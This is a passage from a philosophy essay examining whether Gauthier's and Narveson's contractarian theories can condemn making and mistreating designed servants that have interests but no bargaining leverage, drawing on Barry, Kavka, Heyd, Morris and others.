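None of this requires the maker to be cruel. Barry observes that most of the suffering people inflict on animals in modern societies is incidental to the pursuit of profit or publication. A maker might likewise have no wish to hurt her servants but do so because sparing them costs money.

Infants also have parents who care about them and have leverage of their own, and most disabled people have relatives and friends. A designed servant may have nobody except its owner. If a stranger damages it, the owner can complain, just as Ada's neighbour can complain about an injury to his horse. But the owner's claims don't protect the servant from the owner.

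Design also weakens a reply that works fairly well against Barry's historical cases. A contractarian can say that conquest is usually unprofitable, because conquered people resist and rebel, and that the victors might have done better by trading with them. On this view, people who enslaved their defeated enemies often misjudged their own interests, so the theory can criticise them. Historians can judge how far this is true, but the reply depends on compulsion being difficult, and a maker who can choose what a servant is like can make it easier. The contractarian can still argue that no one will ever make it easy enough, but that is a prediction about technology, and it leaves open what we would owe a powerless servant if someone did make one.

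In one respect, the argument from designed servants has a narrower target than the argument from disability. Allan Gibbard proposed a middle position between self-interest and strict impartiality, in which people are committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well. Barry answered, as Lister reports, that this still allows people to exclude anyone who can't provide benefits, such as those born with severe disabilities. That seems right about disabled people, but a useful servant does provide benefits. If Gibbard's principle applies whether or not the good treatment is voluntary, the servant has a claim under it. So the servant is mainly a problem for theories like Gauthier's, in which benefiting others gives you no claim unless you can also withhold the benefit.

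Gauthier briefly considers redesigning people. In the chapter that Farrelly reprints, he imagines a natural harmony in which people's preferences and abilities fit together so well that they need no moral constraints. He says that achieving this would require reshaping human nature in ways that are impossible until genetic engineering is perfected. Even then, he says, such changes "would surely not be desirable", because they would prevent individuality from developing freely.

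The loss that worries Gauthier falls on the people whose natures are reshaped. Designed servants would also have natures shaped to fit someone else's purposes, but Ada can design only their preferences and keep her own individuality. If she doesn't mind their lack of individuality and they have no leverage to object, his theory gives her no reason not to make them.

### Creating a powerless being and disabling a person

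Premise (3) is about making a being that lacks leverage, not taking leverage away from someone who has it. Suppose Ada slips Ben a drug that makes him permanently docile, so that he works hard for her however she treats him. Gauthier can easily condemn this. Before the drug, Ben could refuse to work with Ada or defend himself against her, so both had something to gain from mutual constraint. Ada also violates the Lockean proviso, because she improves her position by leaving Ben worse off than he would have been in her absence.

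He can also explain why Ada still owes Ben something after the drug has taken effect. If agreements lapsed as soon as one party lost the power to enforce them, each party would have a reason to sign and immediately try to disable the other. Such agreements would be worth very little to anyone, so rational bargainers would want terms that survive a deliberate attack on their leverage. A constrained maximizer keeps such terms even when she could break them safely. Premise (1) therefore needs a small correction, to say that we owe nothing to a being that has no leverage *and never had any*.

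The correction doesn't help a designed servant. The servant could not have bargained at any earlier time, so its maker has no earlier terms to keep.

Now imagine that Ada also builds an exact copy of Ben as he is after taking the drug. The two are equally intelligent and docile, and pain feels the same to both. On this account, she owes Ben a good deal and the copy nothing. A defender can reply that history often makes a moral difference between otherwise identical things. For example, you may ride a bicycle you bought but not an identical one you stole. That is true, but a bicycle's history determines who has a claim to it, whereas here the history is supposed to settle whether Ada may hurt someone who would feel it just as much either way. Ben's history explains well why he has an additional complaint against her, but it is a much less convincing reason to think that the copy has no complaint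 at all.

The distinction between creating and disabling also depends on when a being first acquires standing. Suppose a company alters a human embryo so that it will grow into a docile adult. If moral standing requires only the potential to contribute, as Buchanan takes Gauthier to hold, one might argue that the embryo already had standing and that the company disabled someone. But Gauthier places the unborn outside the morality of mutual advantage. If he is right, a company that acts early enough has created a servant without disabling anyone. A manufacturer of new beings could likewise avoid disabling anyone by putting the restrictions in place before a being has any leverage.

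Barry's historical cases differ on this point. Defeated enemies once had an army, so a contractarian can say that mutually beneficial peace was once possible and criticise the attack that ended that chance. Farm animals are much closer to designed servants. Farmers have bred cattle for docility as well as for meat and milk, and no individual cow ever had leverage that someone took away. Narveson, who defends the exclusion of animals, could treat this as a harmless precedent. Barry would see it as another practice that a theory of mutual advantage can't condemn.

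### Why the servant must have interests

Premise (5) has force only if the servant has interests of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly *for it*. A dishwasher is useful and has no leverage. Making one wrongs no one, and its owner may use it without limit or break it up for parts, yet nobody thinks dishwashers refute Gauthier. The premise should therefore say that it is unacceptable to make beings with interests and then use them without limit.

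This also changes premise (2), which must now claim that the maker can produce a being that is useful, has interests and lacks leverage. The combination is at least coherent, because a being can have interests without having leverage. Hume's creatures fit the description, and so, more or less, does a horse in harness. On Gauthier's theory only leverage brings standing, so neither a servant in agony nor a dishwasher has any. The critic objects that there is an obvious moral difference between them.

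The critic doesn't need a very ambitious theory to make this complaint. Barry recommends starting from a conclusion and looking for the weakest premises that would support it. His example is Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which argues from equal consideration of interests. As Singer uses it, this principle amounts to a duty to maximise total utility, which many people reject even for human beings. But Barry points out that giving animals' interests almost any weight is enough to condemn a great deal of cruelty to them.

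Because (4) allows use *without limit*, the critic only has to show that some limit exists. She can leave open whether it is wrong to make servants, or to have them work without pay. She needs to show only that it would be wrong for Ada to leave a servant in severe pain for a year to save a penny.

Another of Barry's points applies to servants who like their work. R. M. Hare had argued against bear-baiting by pointing out that we would suffer horribly if we were bears. Barry thinks the imaginary change of species adds nothing. Bears suffer when people bait them, and that is already a reason to stop. He makes the same point about political liberty, which animals don't want. On his view, we should consider the desires animals actually have, and what we would want in their place is irrelevant.

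If that is right, we can't show that a servant is badly off merely by saying that we would hate its life. A servant that wants only to work may lose nothing by having no free time. But if it can feel pain, its maker can still hurt it, and (5) still applies. (5) stops applying only if the maker removes everything that could go badly for the servant, and then it is hard to say how the servant differs from a tool. Some people will still object to making a being with such narrow desires. They object to the design rather than the use, so their objection bears on (3).

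It may be hard to tell which kind of servant a maker has produced. We usually recognise suffering by what a being does about it, such as crying out, slowing down or trying to escape. These responses also give the being leverage, since a horse that slows down when its owner beats it gives him a reason to stop. A maker who removes them to get steady work doesn't necessarily remove the pain. The servant could then have strong interests and still look exactly like a tool from the outside.

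A contractarian might object that (5) begs the question, because it attributes to the servant a moral claim that (1) rules out. But (5) is a judgement about a particular case, which people can make without a theory of moral standing. Every reductio relies on a judgement that the other side would have to give up to keep its theory. The argument's force depends on whether we should trust that judgement more than the theory.

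*The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)* reports Kymlicka's view that Hobbesian theories overturn so many of our moral convictions that they are alternatives to morality rather than versions of it. The summary disagrees, because these theories are counter-intuitive on purpose and still allow for genuine right and wrong once people have made their agreement. Gauthier aims to derive morality from non-moral premises, which gives him some reason to discount moral convictions he can't derive. But the conviction behind (5), that there is something we may not do to a helpless being that can suffer, is about as secure as moral convictions get, and seems more secure than the claim that all moral constraints come from mutual advantage.

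People don't always act on that conviction when they stand to gain by ignoring it. Barry says human beings seem to have an inexhaustible capacity for inventing justifications for cruelty, and his examples range from doctrines in Genesis and Exodus to "scientific" racism. If designed servants were profitable, their owners would have a strong motive to believe that the servants had no interests that counted, so the owners' doubts about (5) would be weak evidence against it.

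## Whether Gauthier's own rules forbid making such a servant

Gauthier would concede least by replying that his theory already forbids what Ada wants to do. His Lockean proviso bars people who haven't yet agreed to anything from improving their own position by worsening someone else's. If making a designed servant breaks that rule, premise (3) is false, and Gauthier can condemn Ada without borrowing a moral principle from his critics.

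### Masters who free their slaves

Gauthier defends the proviso in the seventh chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, where he tells a story about a society of masters and slaves. The masters live on what the slaves produce, but coercion burdens the masters and hurts the slaves. Both sides could gain if the masters stopped coercing the slaves and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. The masters free the slaves on that understanding, but the freed slaves see no reason to keep serving them.

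The earlier example shows why. When compelling Ben costs 20, a bargain that starts from what Ada can get by force gives her 90 and him 10. Ben accepts because 10 is better than nothing. But once he is free, he can make 10 on his own, so he gains nothing by working for her.

If compulsion had cost 30, the same bargain would have given Ben 15, which is more than he can make alone. Gauthier thinks Ben should still refuse to serve on those terms. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) sets out the distinction behind this view, between broad and narrow compliance. A broadly compliant person keeps any terms that leave her better off than if nobody co-operated, while a narrowly compliant person keeps only terms that are nearly fair and nearly efficient. Broadly compliant people are easy to take advantage of, and Gauthier argues that among equally rational people only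 narrow compliance is rational.

So Ada can write the gains from force into a contract, but she can't expect anyone to keep it once the force is gone. Uzan-Milofsky says the proviso removes the effects of earlier force, fraud, free riding and parasitism from the bargaining position. Parasitism is Gauthier's word for gaining a benefit while shifting the burden on to someone else. If people choose freely and know their own circumstances, their all accepting the terms is good evidence that the terms are impartial, but acceptance under threat is not.

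The masters may also gain more from free workers on fair terms, as Ada does when forcing Ben to work would waste more than half of what they could make together. Force may well waste that much if Ben is an engineer, but less if he picks cotton.

Ada's neighbours might give her a further reason to deal fairly. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog summary of the book, reads the seventh chapter as an argument that a co-operative society must exclude people who get ahead at others' expense, just as it excludes people who break agreements. If compulsion costs 20, Ada gets 30 more by force than on fair terms, so neighbours who refuse to deal with slaveholders could change her mind by withholding anything worth more than 30 to her. Uzan-Milofsky objects that it is hard to stop someone from using a road or a lighthouse, and that Gauthier never explains how a society would exclude people or what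 that would cost.

The neighbours also need a reason to go to the trouble. If Ada enslaves Ben, she may enslave them too when she gets the chance, because they are much like him. They have less to fear from someone who keeps a thousand docile servants that she made herself, because she knows the neighbours aren't docile.

### Whether the proviso covers the servant

Gauthier says in the chapter that Farrelly reprints that the proviso applies only among beings who can hope to co-operate for mutual benefit. This follows from how he defends it. He treats the proviso as a precondition of agreement, and nobody gains by accepting it where no agreement is in prospect. The masters in his story should give up what they took by force because they want willing service and can't get it any other way. If they could, they would have no reason in the story to change.

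Gauthier doesn't count a horse and its rider as co-operating, even though the horse's strength complements the rider's sense of direction. So a defender who argues that Ada and her servant can hope to co-operate needs to show more than that a well-designed servant would complement its owner better than most human employees do.

Gauthier could instead drop the restriction. Uzan-Milofsky notices that Gauthier argues that the proviso is impartial before he argues that it is rational, the reverse of his usual order. The argument from impartiality might extend to the servant, since Ada is hardly being impartial if she hurts it for her own gain. But Gauthier's claim to derive morality from non-moral premises depends on the argument from rationality, which gives Ada no reason to accept a limit that brings her nothing in return.

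### A baseline for someone who would not have existed

Suppose Gauthier dropped the restriction anyway and let the proviso protect anyone whose situation can get worse. In the example, Ben could make 10 alone, so the proviso restored him to that baseline after Ada had left him with nothing. A servant's baseline would likewise be how it would have fared without Ada. But Ada made the servant, so without her it would not have existed.

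A servant that nobody made isn't in any situation, good or bad, so Ada can't have made its situation worse by creating it. We can't put its situation at 0, because Ben at 0 is a person who exists and has nothing. Some philosophers compare existing with not existing, and say that a life harms the person who lives it if it contains more bad than good. On their view, the proviso would forbid Ada from making a servant whose life is not worth living. It would still allow her to leave a servant in severe pain for a year to save a penny, provided the rest of its life was pleasant enough.

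Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) raised the same difficulty about human children. Who will exist depends on the exact conditions of conception, so a small change in those conditions produces somebody else. Kazez's *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells Kavka's best-known case. A couple who want a $50,000 yacht sign an irrevocable contract to produce a child as a slave for a wealthy man. The master is fairly humane, and the child grows up to think his life worth living. He would be much better off free, but if his parents hadn't signed the contract, any child they had would have been a different one.

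Most people think the couple did something wrong in creating the child, apart from selling him. The proviso doesn't seem able to explain this, because the couple gained a yacht without worsening the child's position.

One suggestion in the discussion below Kazez's post is that you can wrong someone without harming him. Suppose a flight attendant bars a Muslim passenger from a plane out of prejudice, and the plane crashes. She has saved his life but still wronged him. Gauthier can partly agree, because his test is about how someone could *expect* to fare, and the passenger could expect to land safely. This reasoning doesn't extend to the slave child, who had no expectations for his parents to disappoint.

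Kazez suggests instead that the couple knowingly caused many miserable moments and can't justify them by pointing to slightly more good ones. She compares them to a mother who alternates between wildly fun and wildly nasty when she skips her medicine. The children might end up with a little more fun than misery, but that wouldn't excuse her. A commenter replies that from the slave's point of view the bad moments are worth it, because he would not otherwise exist. The medicine case doesn't quite answer this, since the children would have existed anyway and would have been happier if their mother had taken her medicine. Kazez also relies on a general duty not to cause suffering, which Gauthier would have to derive from an agreement.

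Kavka's own solution extends Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. The extended rule fits designed servants almost perfectly. But it is the kind of principle a contractualist would hold, and Ada could reject it without making any mistake that Gauthier recognises.

Gauthier is in a better position to condemn the man who bought the child. If that man disappeared, the child would be free and better off, so in a clear sense his presence makes the child worse off. A human child will also grow up able to refuse, bargain and run away, which gives other people some prospect of co-operating with him. A designed servant might be no better off without its master and might never gain those abilities.

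Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, would deny that the couple wronged the child by creating him. He holds a strict "person-affecting" view, on which things have value only in relation to the needs, wants and interests of actual people. Someone whose existence depends on our choice therefore has no claim on how we make it, and those who choose answer only to themselves. He applies this to whether we create people, how many we create and what they will be like. If he is right, premise (3) covers Ada's decision to make her servants docile as well as her decision to make them at all. He admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

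But Heyd's view doesn't establish premise (4). Once the servant exists, it is no longer a merely possible being, and things can go well or badly for it. Heyd writes about human beings, but if we extend his view to a servant with interests, Ada might wrong nobody by making the servant and still wrong it by hurting it afterwards. Gauthier can't object to the hurting on the same grounds, because on his account a being doesn't acquire standing merely by existing and having interests. So a critic can accept everything Heyd says about creation and still make the designed-servant argument.

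### No interaction or no agreement

Gauthier measures gains from what each person would have with no interaction at all. The main alternative is to measure from what each would have if they went on living side by side without an agreement, working, raiding and guarding against raids. The economist James Buchanan (not the philosopher Allen Buchanan) takes this view in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He accepts that the resulting contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than subsistence.

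Buchanan's baseline has the advantage of being what Ada actually faces if talks fail. She can get 80 by force, so she has no obvious reason to bargain as if she had only 10. Uzan-Milofsky makes the related complaint that Gauthier builds impartiality into his idea of a fully rational bargainer, and so assumes moral standards that he claims to derive. Gauthier answers with the story of the masters, who find that a bargain based on force no longer holds when the force stops. That is a good answer if the stronger party needs willing compliance and can get it only on fair terms.

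This dispute makes little difference for a designed servant. With no agreement, the servant would have whatever Ada chose to give it, and with no interaction it wouldn't exist. A defender of Gauthier could compromise by holding the servant's existence fixed and asking how it would fare if Ada left it alone from now on. The same comparison condemned the master in Kavka's case.

Suppose the servant could make 10 by itself. The proviso would then require Ada to leave it with at least 10, though she could keep the other 90 if it worked willingly for 10. But she also decides how well it can manage without her. If she designs it to depend on food or parts that only she supplies, it would have nothing without her, and the proviso would allow her to leave it with nothing.

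| What we imagine away | How the servant would fare | What the proviso requires of Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, from before she made it | It would not exist | Nothing |
| Ada from now on, if it can support itself | 10 | To leave it with at least 10 |
| Ada from now on, if it needs her supplies | As badly as if she abandoned it | To treat it no worse than that |
| Only the agreement | However she chose to treat it | Nothing |

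The third row is troubling because it allows Ada to treat the servant worse if she makes abandonment terrible for it. If the servant would starve slowly without her, she could harm it a good deal before it was worse off than if she had left.

A defender could use some flexibility in Gauthier's comparison. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of a tax inspector who is never at his desk when you call about your file. His absence makes you worse off, so it would be silly to compare your situation with a world without him. You needed whoever held that job to be there. Similarly, one could say that a servant needs somebody to look after it, and ask how it would have fared with another keeper in Ada's place. But a tax inspector's duties to you come from an institution. If nobody has agreed on what keepers owe to servants, the other keeper would be another self-interested person, who might treat the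 servant exactly as Ada does.

### When the servant is willing

The masters' reason for freeing their slaves depends on the waste that force causes, and a designer can reduce that waste. In the earlier case, force wastes 60 of the 100, so Ada does better to free Ben and take her 50 on fair terms. If she can design a worker whose compulsion wastes only 45, she gets 55 by force and no longer has a reason to offer fair terms. If force and fair terms are her only options, the new design gains her 5 and leaves the worker with nothing instead of 50.

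If the servant is built to be willing, Ada loses nothing to compulsion and keeps the full 100. She gets the arrangement that the masters in Gauthier's story hoped for. They expected the slaves to go on serving without the whips, but were disappointed because the slaves had purposes of their own. Ada's servant doesn't even have to be broadly compliant, since it would keep terms that gave it no benefit.

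Gauthier says that everyone in a fully co-operative venture interacts willingly. This servant is willing, so it may count as a participant entitled to a share under his bargaining rule. But if it wants only to serve, the rule would still let Ada keep the whole product, because shares are measured in utility, the satisfaction of each party's own preferences. The servant already gets everything it could claim, so its relative concession is 0, and so is Ada's. The result would be the same if the work were painful, provided the servant preferred serving in pain to not serving. Gauthier asks that preferences be coherent and considered, and such a preference could be both.

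Gauthier might reply that Ada gave the servant its preference, and that the proviso excludes the effects of force and fraud. This would be right if she had drugged Ben. But when she designed the servant, there was nobody yet to force or deceive. Parasitism fits better, because the servant does the work and Ada takes the benefit. But to say that she has shifted a burden on to it, we would need to know how it would have fared otherwise, and we can't work that out from Gauthier's baseline.

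Gauthier can treat voluntary acceptance as a sign of fair terms because people who look after their own interests will refuse bad ones. Ada's servant would accept any terms, so its acceptance isn't evidence that these are fair.

### Natural harmony and the liberal individual

Ada and her servants have come close to the natural harmony that Gauthier thought "would surely not be desirable" even if genetic engineering could produce it. This remark is hard to turn into an objection to what Ada has done, because on his theory value depends on people's considered preferences, so nothing is desirable except to somebody. In the same passage, which is about the place of morality in an ideal human life, he says that his theory leaves the content of human desires entirely open. He claims only that if human individuality is to bloom, we must expect some conflict between people's aims. Someone who wants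 individuality to bloom everywhere therefore has a reason not to make servants of this kind, but Ada may want it only for herself and her friends.

The last chapter of *Morals by Agreement* describes Gauthier's "liberal individual". She forms her own idea of a good life, chooses her attachments, and comes to value co-operation with others for its own sake as well as for what it brings her. She can also examine and change how she reasons. Uzan-Milofsky quotes a related passage in which Gauthier says that a truly just person's feelings are engaged when she recognises that an action is just. Such a person might well be repelled by the idea of manufacturing beings who lack everything she values in herself.

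A just person is moved by recognising what justice requires. If Gauthier is right, justice requires nothing towards a being with whom she has no prospect of mutual benefit, so her sense of justice can't be what repels her from making servants. If she recoils from making them, it must be because of some other feeling, and Gauthier doesn't claim that everyone is rationally required to have it.

A maker who doesn't share the ideal would need a reason to adopt it. Gauthier can offer only the reason he gives for becoming a constrained maximizer, which is that other people will co-operate with you if you are disposed to treat them fairly. Ada can fully meet that condition and still keep a thousand servants, just as slave traders could be scrupulous about their contracts with one another.

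Gauthier warns against the "most dangerous vanity" of thinking yourself so superior to your fellows that you can safely ignore their interests. He has in mind people who overestimate themselves and run into trouble when others fight back or stop dealing with them. Ada isn't overestimating herself if she thinks she can safely ignore her servants' interests, because she designed them to make that safe.

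## Accepting the conclusion

A contractarian who can't show that Gauthier's rules protect the servant can keep the exclusion thesis by denying premise (5). On this reply, people may make powerless beings and use them without limit, and the fact that most of us find this appalling doesn't count against the theory. Gauthier and Narveson both accept similar conclusions about other beings. Neither seems to have written about beings designed to serve, so we have to infer from their general view what they would say about Ada.

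### How far Gauthier and Narveson go

Gauthier acknowledges early in *Morals by Agreement* that the morality he derives will differ in places from the one people learn from parents and teachers. He doesn't treat the exclusion of animals and severely disabled people as a reason to revise his theory.

Gauthier's later work changes how co-operators divide their gains. In the 2013 article that introduced his new rule, he also argues that following the principles people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. The exclusion remains, because both the rule and the argument concern people who already have something to gain from associating. They might soften it when Ada could spare her servant pain without losing anything herself, since Gauthier's co-operators don't leave a possible benefit unused. But this assumes that the servant is one of the parties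 whose benefits count. And if sparing the servant costs Ada even a penny, the new account gives her no reason to do it.

Narveson openly accepts the result for animals. *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights* (Jamieson, 1981) describes him as suggesting that rational egoism could exclude animals from morality without denying that they can suffer. Narveson grants that they have interests, in the sense that premise (5) requires, and excludes them anyway. Tom Regan, one of the best-known defenders of animal rights, criticised Narveson's position at some length in a book. Narveson then presented his alternative to Regan's view at a symposium with him, in *A case against animal rights* (1986), which the Humane Society of the United States published.

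Narveson doesn't accept the same conclusion about human beings. Jamieson objects that an egoist who is indifferent to animals on principle may have to be just as indifferent to "marginal humans", a term philosophers used for people such as those with severe mental impairments. Narveson had tried to avoid this by arguing, as Jamieson reports it, that people want to protect impaired people they love much more than they want to harm impaired strangers, so they have a reason to include all impaired people in morality. But designed servants are nobody's relatives, so this argument leaves them outside morality, along with animals.

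One of Narveson's complaints about animals is that they can't make agreements, so he might not exclude a servant that can talk and keep promises. But Sanders (2007), in *Contracting Justice*, gives a reason to think this complaint matters less than it seems to. Narveson's "Social Contract" is a pattern in which each person holds back on condition that others do the same, without anyone signing or discussing anything. Sanders points out that wolves in a pack show similar restraint. If wolves can do that, the main reason for leaving animals out must be that people would gain too little by restraining themselves, which is equally true of Ada's servant.

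### Whether intuitions about the powerless count

The critic bases premise (5) on the conviction that there are things we may not do to a helpless being that can suffer. Narveson argues generally against relying on such convictions, and he gives a chapter of *The Libertarian Idea* to intuitionism, the view that some moral claims are evident without further argument. As Sanders summarises the objection, competing intuitions can't persuade anyone, and a foundation for morality should be something everyone can agree on. If Ada thinks it is fine to hurt her servants and her critic thinks it is monstrous, repeating the conviction more firmly gives her no reason to change her mind. Narveson writes that there are no "bedrock" moral reasons, only ordinary reasons for insisting that people behave in certain ways.

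A contractarian could also explain the conviction without supposing that it is true. Among people of roughly equal power, a settled aversion to cruelty is useful, because someone who checks whether each victim can retaliate will sometimes get it wrong and will make her neighbours nervous. Such an aversion will persist even when a particular victim is harmless. The critic may recoil from what Ada does much as a visitor feels afraid on a glass floor that she knows will hold her.

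That is plausible as psychology, but it applies equally well to our aversion to cheating Ben, which Gauthier doesn't think is a mistake. The visitor's fear is misplaced because we know independently that fear is for warning us about falls and that she won't fall. To call the critic's aversion misplaced in the same way, we would already have to know that cruelty is wrong only when the victim has leverage. The explanation therefore can't help establish the exclusion thesis.

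Narveson has relied on intuitions himself. In 1977 he suggested that egoism might give a coherent and fairly smooth account of our moral intuitions, and he used this against the claim that we have as much reason to believe in animals' rights as in our own. If our intuitions can count in favour of egoism, they should also count against it when they conflict with it. He may have changed his mind before he wrote the chapter on intuitionism.

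A contractarian who gives intuitions no weight has trouble showing that his theory is a theory of morality. Gauthier claims to have derived *morality* from the theory of rational choice, so he needs some way to show that the result is morality and not just prudent advice for dealing with people who can harm us. The obvious way is to check that it forbids things we already think wrong, such as theft and breaking promises. But that uses our moral convictions as a test, so he can't count the cases his theory passes and ignore the case of the servant, which it fails.

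He could answer that we identify morality by its function. Narveson says that moral requirements override individual inclinations, and he describes moral principles as rules "that everyone has good reason for wanting everyone to act on". The constraints on Ada's dealings with Ben fit this description regardless of anyone's intuitions.

This is a good answer, but a lot depends on who counts as "everyone". If the servant counts, no rule about the treatment of servants qualifies, because Ada has no reason to want a rule against hurting them and a servant that feels pain has no reason to want a rule that allows it. Ada would then be free to hurt the servant only in the sense that people in Hobbes's state of nature are free to hurt each other, and the servant would be just as free to poison her. If "everyone" includes only those who have leverage, the definition already contains the exclusion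 thesis and can't be used to defend it.

The functional definition also has odd results. A corporation feels nothing, but it can withhold a great deal from Ada if she cheats it. She would therefore have the same kind of duties to the corporation as to Ben, and none to a servant in agony. "Co-operation" would be a clearer name for this system than "morality".

Narveson may be able to accept that name. Sanders notes that Narveson separates "social" morality, his main subject, from a "personal" morality that he acknowledges but sets aside. Narveson could say that cruelty to servants is a matter of personal morality, so Ada's neighbours may despise her for it but have no grounds for insisting that she stop. Gauthier can't easily say this if agreement is the only source of moral constraint. And if the theory covers only co-operation, the exclusion thesis means only that we owe the powerless nothing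 *as partners in co-operation*, which the critic can accept while still saying that Ada wrongs her servant.

### Reasons for someone who doesn't care

The contractarian can ask the critic in turn what reason Ada has to treat her servants better, given that she doesn't care what happens to them. Gauthier answers such questions by appealing to self-interest, which Moore, in *Gauthier contractarian morality*, calls an unproblematic motive for action.

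His rivals have more trouble. A utilitarian will tell Ada that the servant's pain outweighs the penny she saves. Narveson, a former utilitarian, replies that putting the general good above an individual's own rests on either a definition or an intuition, and that someone who doesn't share it can ignore it. He credits the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick with seeing this.

A Kantian will say Ada is being irrational, but she can consistently want everybody to follow the rule "use powerless beings as you like", because she knows she will never be one. The Kantian may answer that a rational servant is an end in itself, and Ada will ask why that should matter to her. Narveson thinks Kant can't explain how it could. On his reading, Kant divides each person into a side that pursues their interests and a side that obeys the moral law, and can't intelligibly explain how the moral side ever wins.

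If the critic has to give Ada a reason that she must accept no matter what she cares about, the critic probably fails. But Gauthier doesn't fully meet this demand either, even for Ada's dealings with Ben, because she benefits from honesty only if people are good enough at detecting cheats. If the constrained maximizers in the earlier example recognise each other nine times in ten but cheats fool them six times in ten, Ada does better by cheating, and Gauthier can give her no reason to deal honestly with Ben.

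Gauthier's agreement is also hypothetical. Ada might accept that she should keep promises she has made, but ask why she should keep terms that she *would* have accepted in a negotiation that never took place. Gauthier answers that living by such terms brings society close to being a voluntary association, but Ada may not share that ideal. His argument also doesn't work on someone who doesn't care about her own future, since the benefits of a co-operative disposition mostly come later. He therefore still makes some assumptions about Ada, though he assumes much less than the utilitarian does.

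A contractarian can reply that he doesn't need a reason that works for every conceivable person. People are fairly good at spotting cheats, and nearly everyone cares about their own future, so Gauthier gives most people a reason to be honest in most of their dealings. The utilitarian and the Kantian give an indifferent person no such reason. This advantage would be a strong reason to prefer Gauthier's theory if we wanted something to say to Ada.

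But this reply gives up the principle the contractarian used against the critic. If a skilled cheat wrongs Ben even though she had no reason of her own to be honest with him, then people can wrong someone without having a reason of their own to act otherwise. Ada's indifference therefore doesn't show that she does nothing wrong to her servant. To avoid this, the contractarian would have to say that a skilled enough cheat doesn't wrong Ben either. Some will say so, and their position is consistent, but it makes what others owe Ben depend on how well they lie, which is at least as hard to believe as the conclusion about servants.

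### Kindness without duty

The contractarian can make the conclusion sound less harsh by pointing out that Ada may owe the servant nothing without this being a recommendation to hurt it. She may treat her servants very well because she is fond of them or finds cruelty ugly. Other people's feelings can also give her indirect duties. If her neighbours hate to see servants suffer, they may offer her something in return for treating hers gently, and she then owes it to the neighbours to do so.

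In an essay that Animals Voice reprints, Regan describes the consequences of the contractarian view he is attacking. Our duties concerning animals would depend on how much people care about them. People feel little or nothing for farm animals and laboratory rats, so the duties concerning them would grow weaker, "perhaps to the vanishing point". On this view, the animals' pain is real but isn't wrong if no one minds it.

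It is fairly easy to work out when Ada's neighbours could protect her servants in this way. Let $h$ be what she gains each year by treating the servants harshly. If $n$ neighbours would each give up as much as $w$ to stop her, they can offer her terms worth accepting only if

$$nw > h.$$

Suppose Ada has 1,000 servants and saves 1 on each by neglecting them, so $h$ is 1,000. Sixty neighbours who would each give up 10 can offer only 600, so no agreement is worth making. If each would give up 20, they can offer 1,200 and Ada will accept. The servants' pain doesn't appear in the formula, so if it doubled and the neighbours didn't notice, Ada's duties would stay the same.

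Tastes can also count against the servants. If thirty other people would each pay Ada 10 a year to watch her servants suffer, her gain from harsh treatment rises to 1,300, and the neighbours' 1,200 is no longer enough to outweigh it. A contractarian can hope that few people have such tastes, but he can't say that the spectators' pleasure shouldn't count, because that would be a moral judgement about the servants and he has no agreement to derive it from.

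Now suppose that nobody except Ada knows or cares what happens to her servants. An indirect duty has to be owed to someone, and the only candidate is Ada. But if she owes it to herself to be kind, she can release herself whenever kindness becomes inconvenient. Narveson can't appeal to such a duty anyway, because, as Sanders explains, he agrees with Hobbes that morality doesn't exist for a solitary person. Alone with a thousand servants, Ada is in the same moral position as a castaway on an empty island. The servants may live well for years if she is fond of them, but if she then gets bored, she breaks no duty by letting them starve.

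The contractarian will say that he has already accepted this. He can add that a direct duty wouldn't ensure that the servants are fed either, since an owner who doesn't care about them won't care about her duties to them. In practice, an affectionate owner who thinks she owes them nothing protects them better than a callous one who thinks she owes them a great deal. Many people treat their dogs well without any view on whether dogs have rights.

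This is true, but duties also affect what other people may do. Suppose a stranger discovers Ada's servants and takes one of them to safety. If Ada was wronging the servant, the stranger has plausibly rescued it. On Gauthier's account, Ada has exclusive rights in her property, the servant has no rights, and the stranger has made Ada worse off without compensating her. He has therefore stolen from her and owes her a servant. The same would presumably follow from Narveson's libertarian rules. The contractarian doesn't recommend cruelty, but he does give Ada a claim against anyone who interferes with it, unless enough people who care about the servants can get her to agree to different terms.

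## Bringing the powerless back in by concern, insurance or convention

Contractarians who find that result hard to accept can keep the exclusion thesis and deny (B), the assumption that nobody with moral standing has a claim that limits how Ada uses her servants. They must then explain why people with leverage would agree to protect beings without it. They have proposed several explanations, mostly with animals or severely disabled people in mind.

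### Contractors who care about others

Christopher Morris, in *Moral Standing and Rational-Choice Contractarianism* (1991), distinguishes primary from secondary moral standing. A being has primary standing if others can gain from mutual constraint with it. It has secondary standing if those with primary standing care about it enough to include it in the terms of their agreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on Andrew I. Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and later harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

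This gives Rosko more than an indirect duty would. If Jane owed her restraint only to Bob, he could release her from it whenever he tired of the dog, but he can't cancel it alone if she owes it to Rosko too. Bob and Jane made the agreement, though, and could presumably change it together without Rosko having any say.

Cohen allows for unequal standing, which he says needn't license the oppression that egalitarians fear. Even unequal standing could be enough to answer the designed-servant argument as stated. A servant with very little standing would still have some claim against Ada, which conflicts with premise (4), that she may use the servant *without limit*.

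Gauthier deliberately leaves this kind of concern out of the bargain. One reason, which Susan Dimock has developed, is that other people can exploit someone's attachments. Suppose Bob and Jane can produce 40 together and nothing apart, and they divide the gain equally, so each gets 20. Now suppose protecting Rosko is worth 6 to Bob and leaves Jane worse off by 2. Protecting him raises the total gain to 44, so each should get 22. Bob already has 6 from knowing that Rosko is safe, so Jane takes 24 of the goods and he takes only 16, which is 4 less than he would get if he didn't care about the dog. Dimock's worry is mainly about women, whom many societies train from childhood to put others' well-being first. Donald Hubin makes the opposite complaint, that real people have attachments and may not keep terms designed for people without them.

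If the bargain takes account of contractors' concern for others, it protects some beings much better than others. Julia Tanner objects that contractors might protect only the kinds of animal they like, and only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests. Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that most severely disabled children have parents who love them, but once the parents die, there may be nobody else who does.

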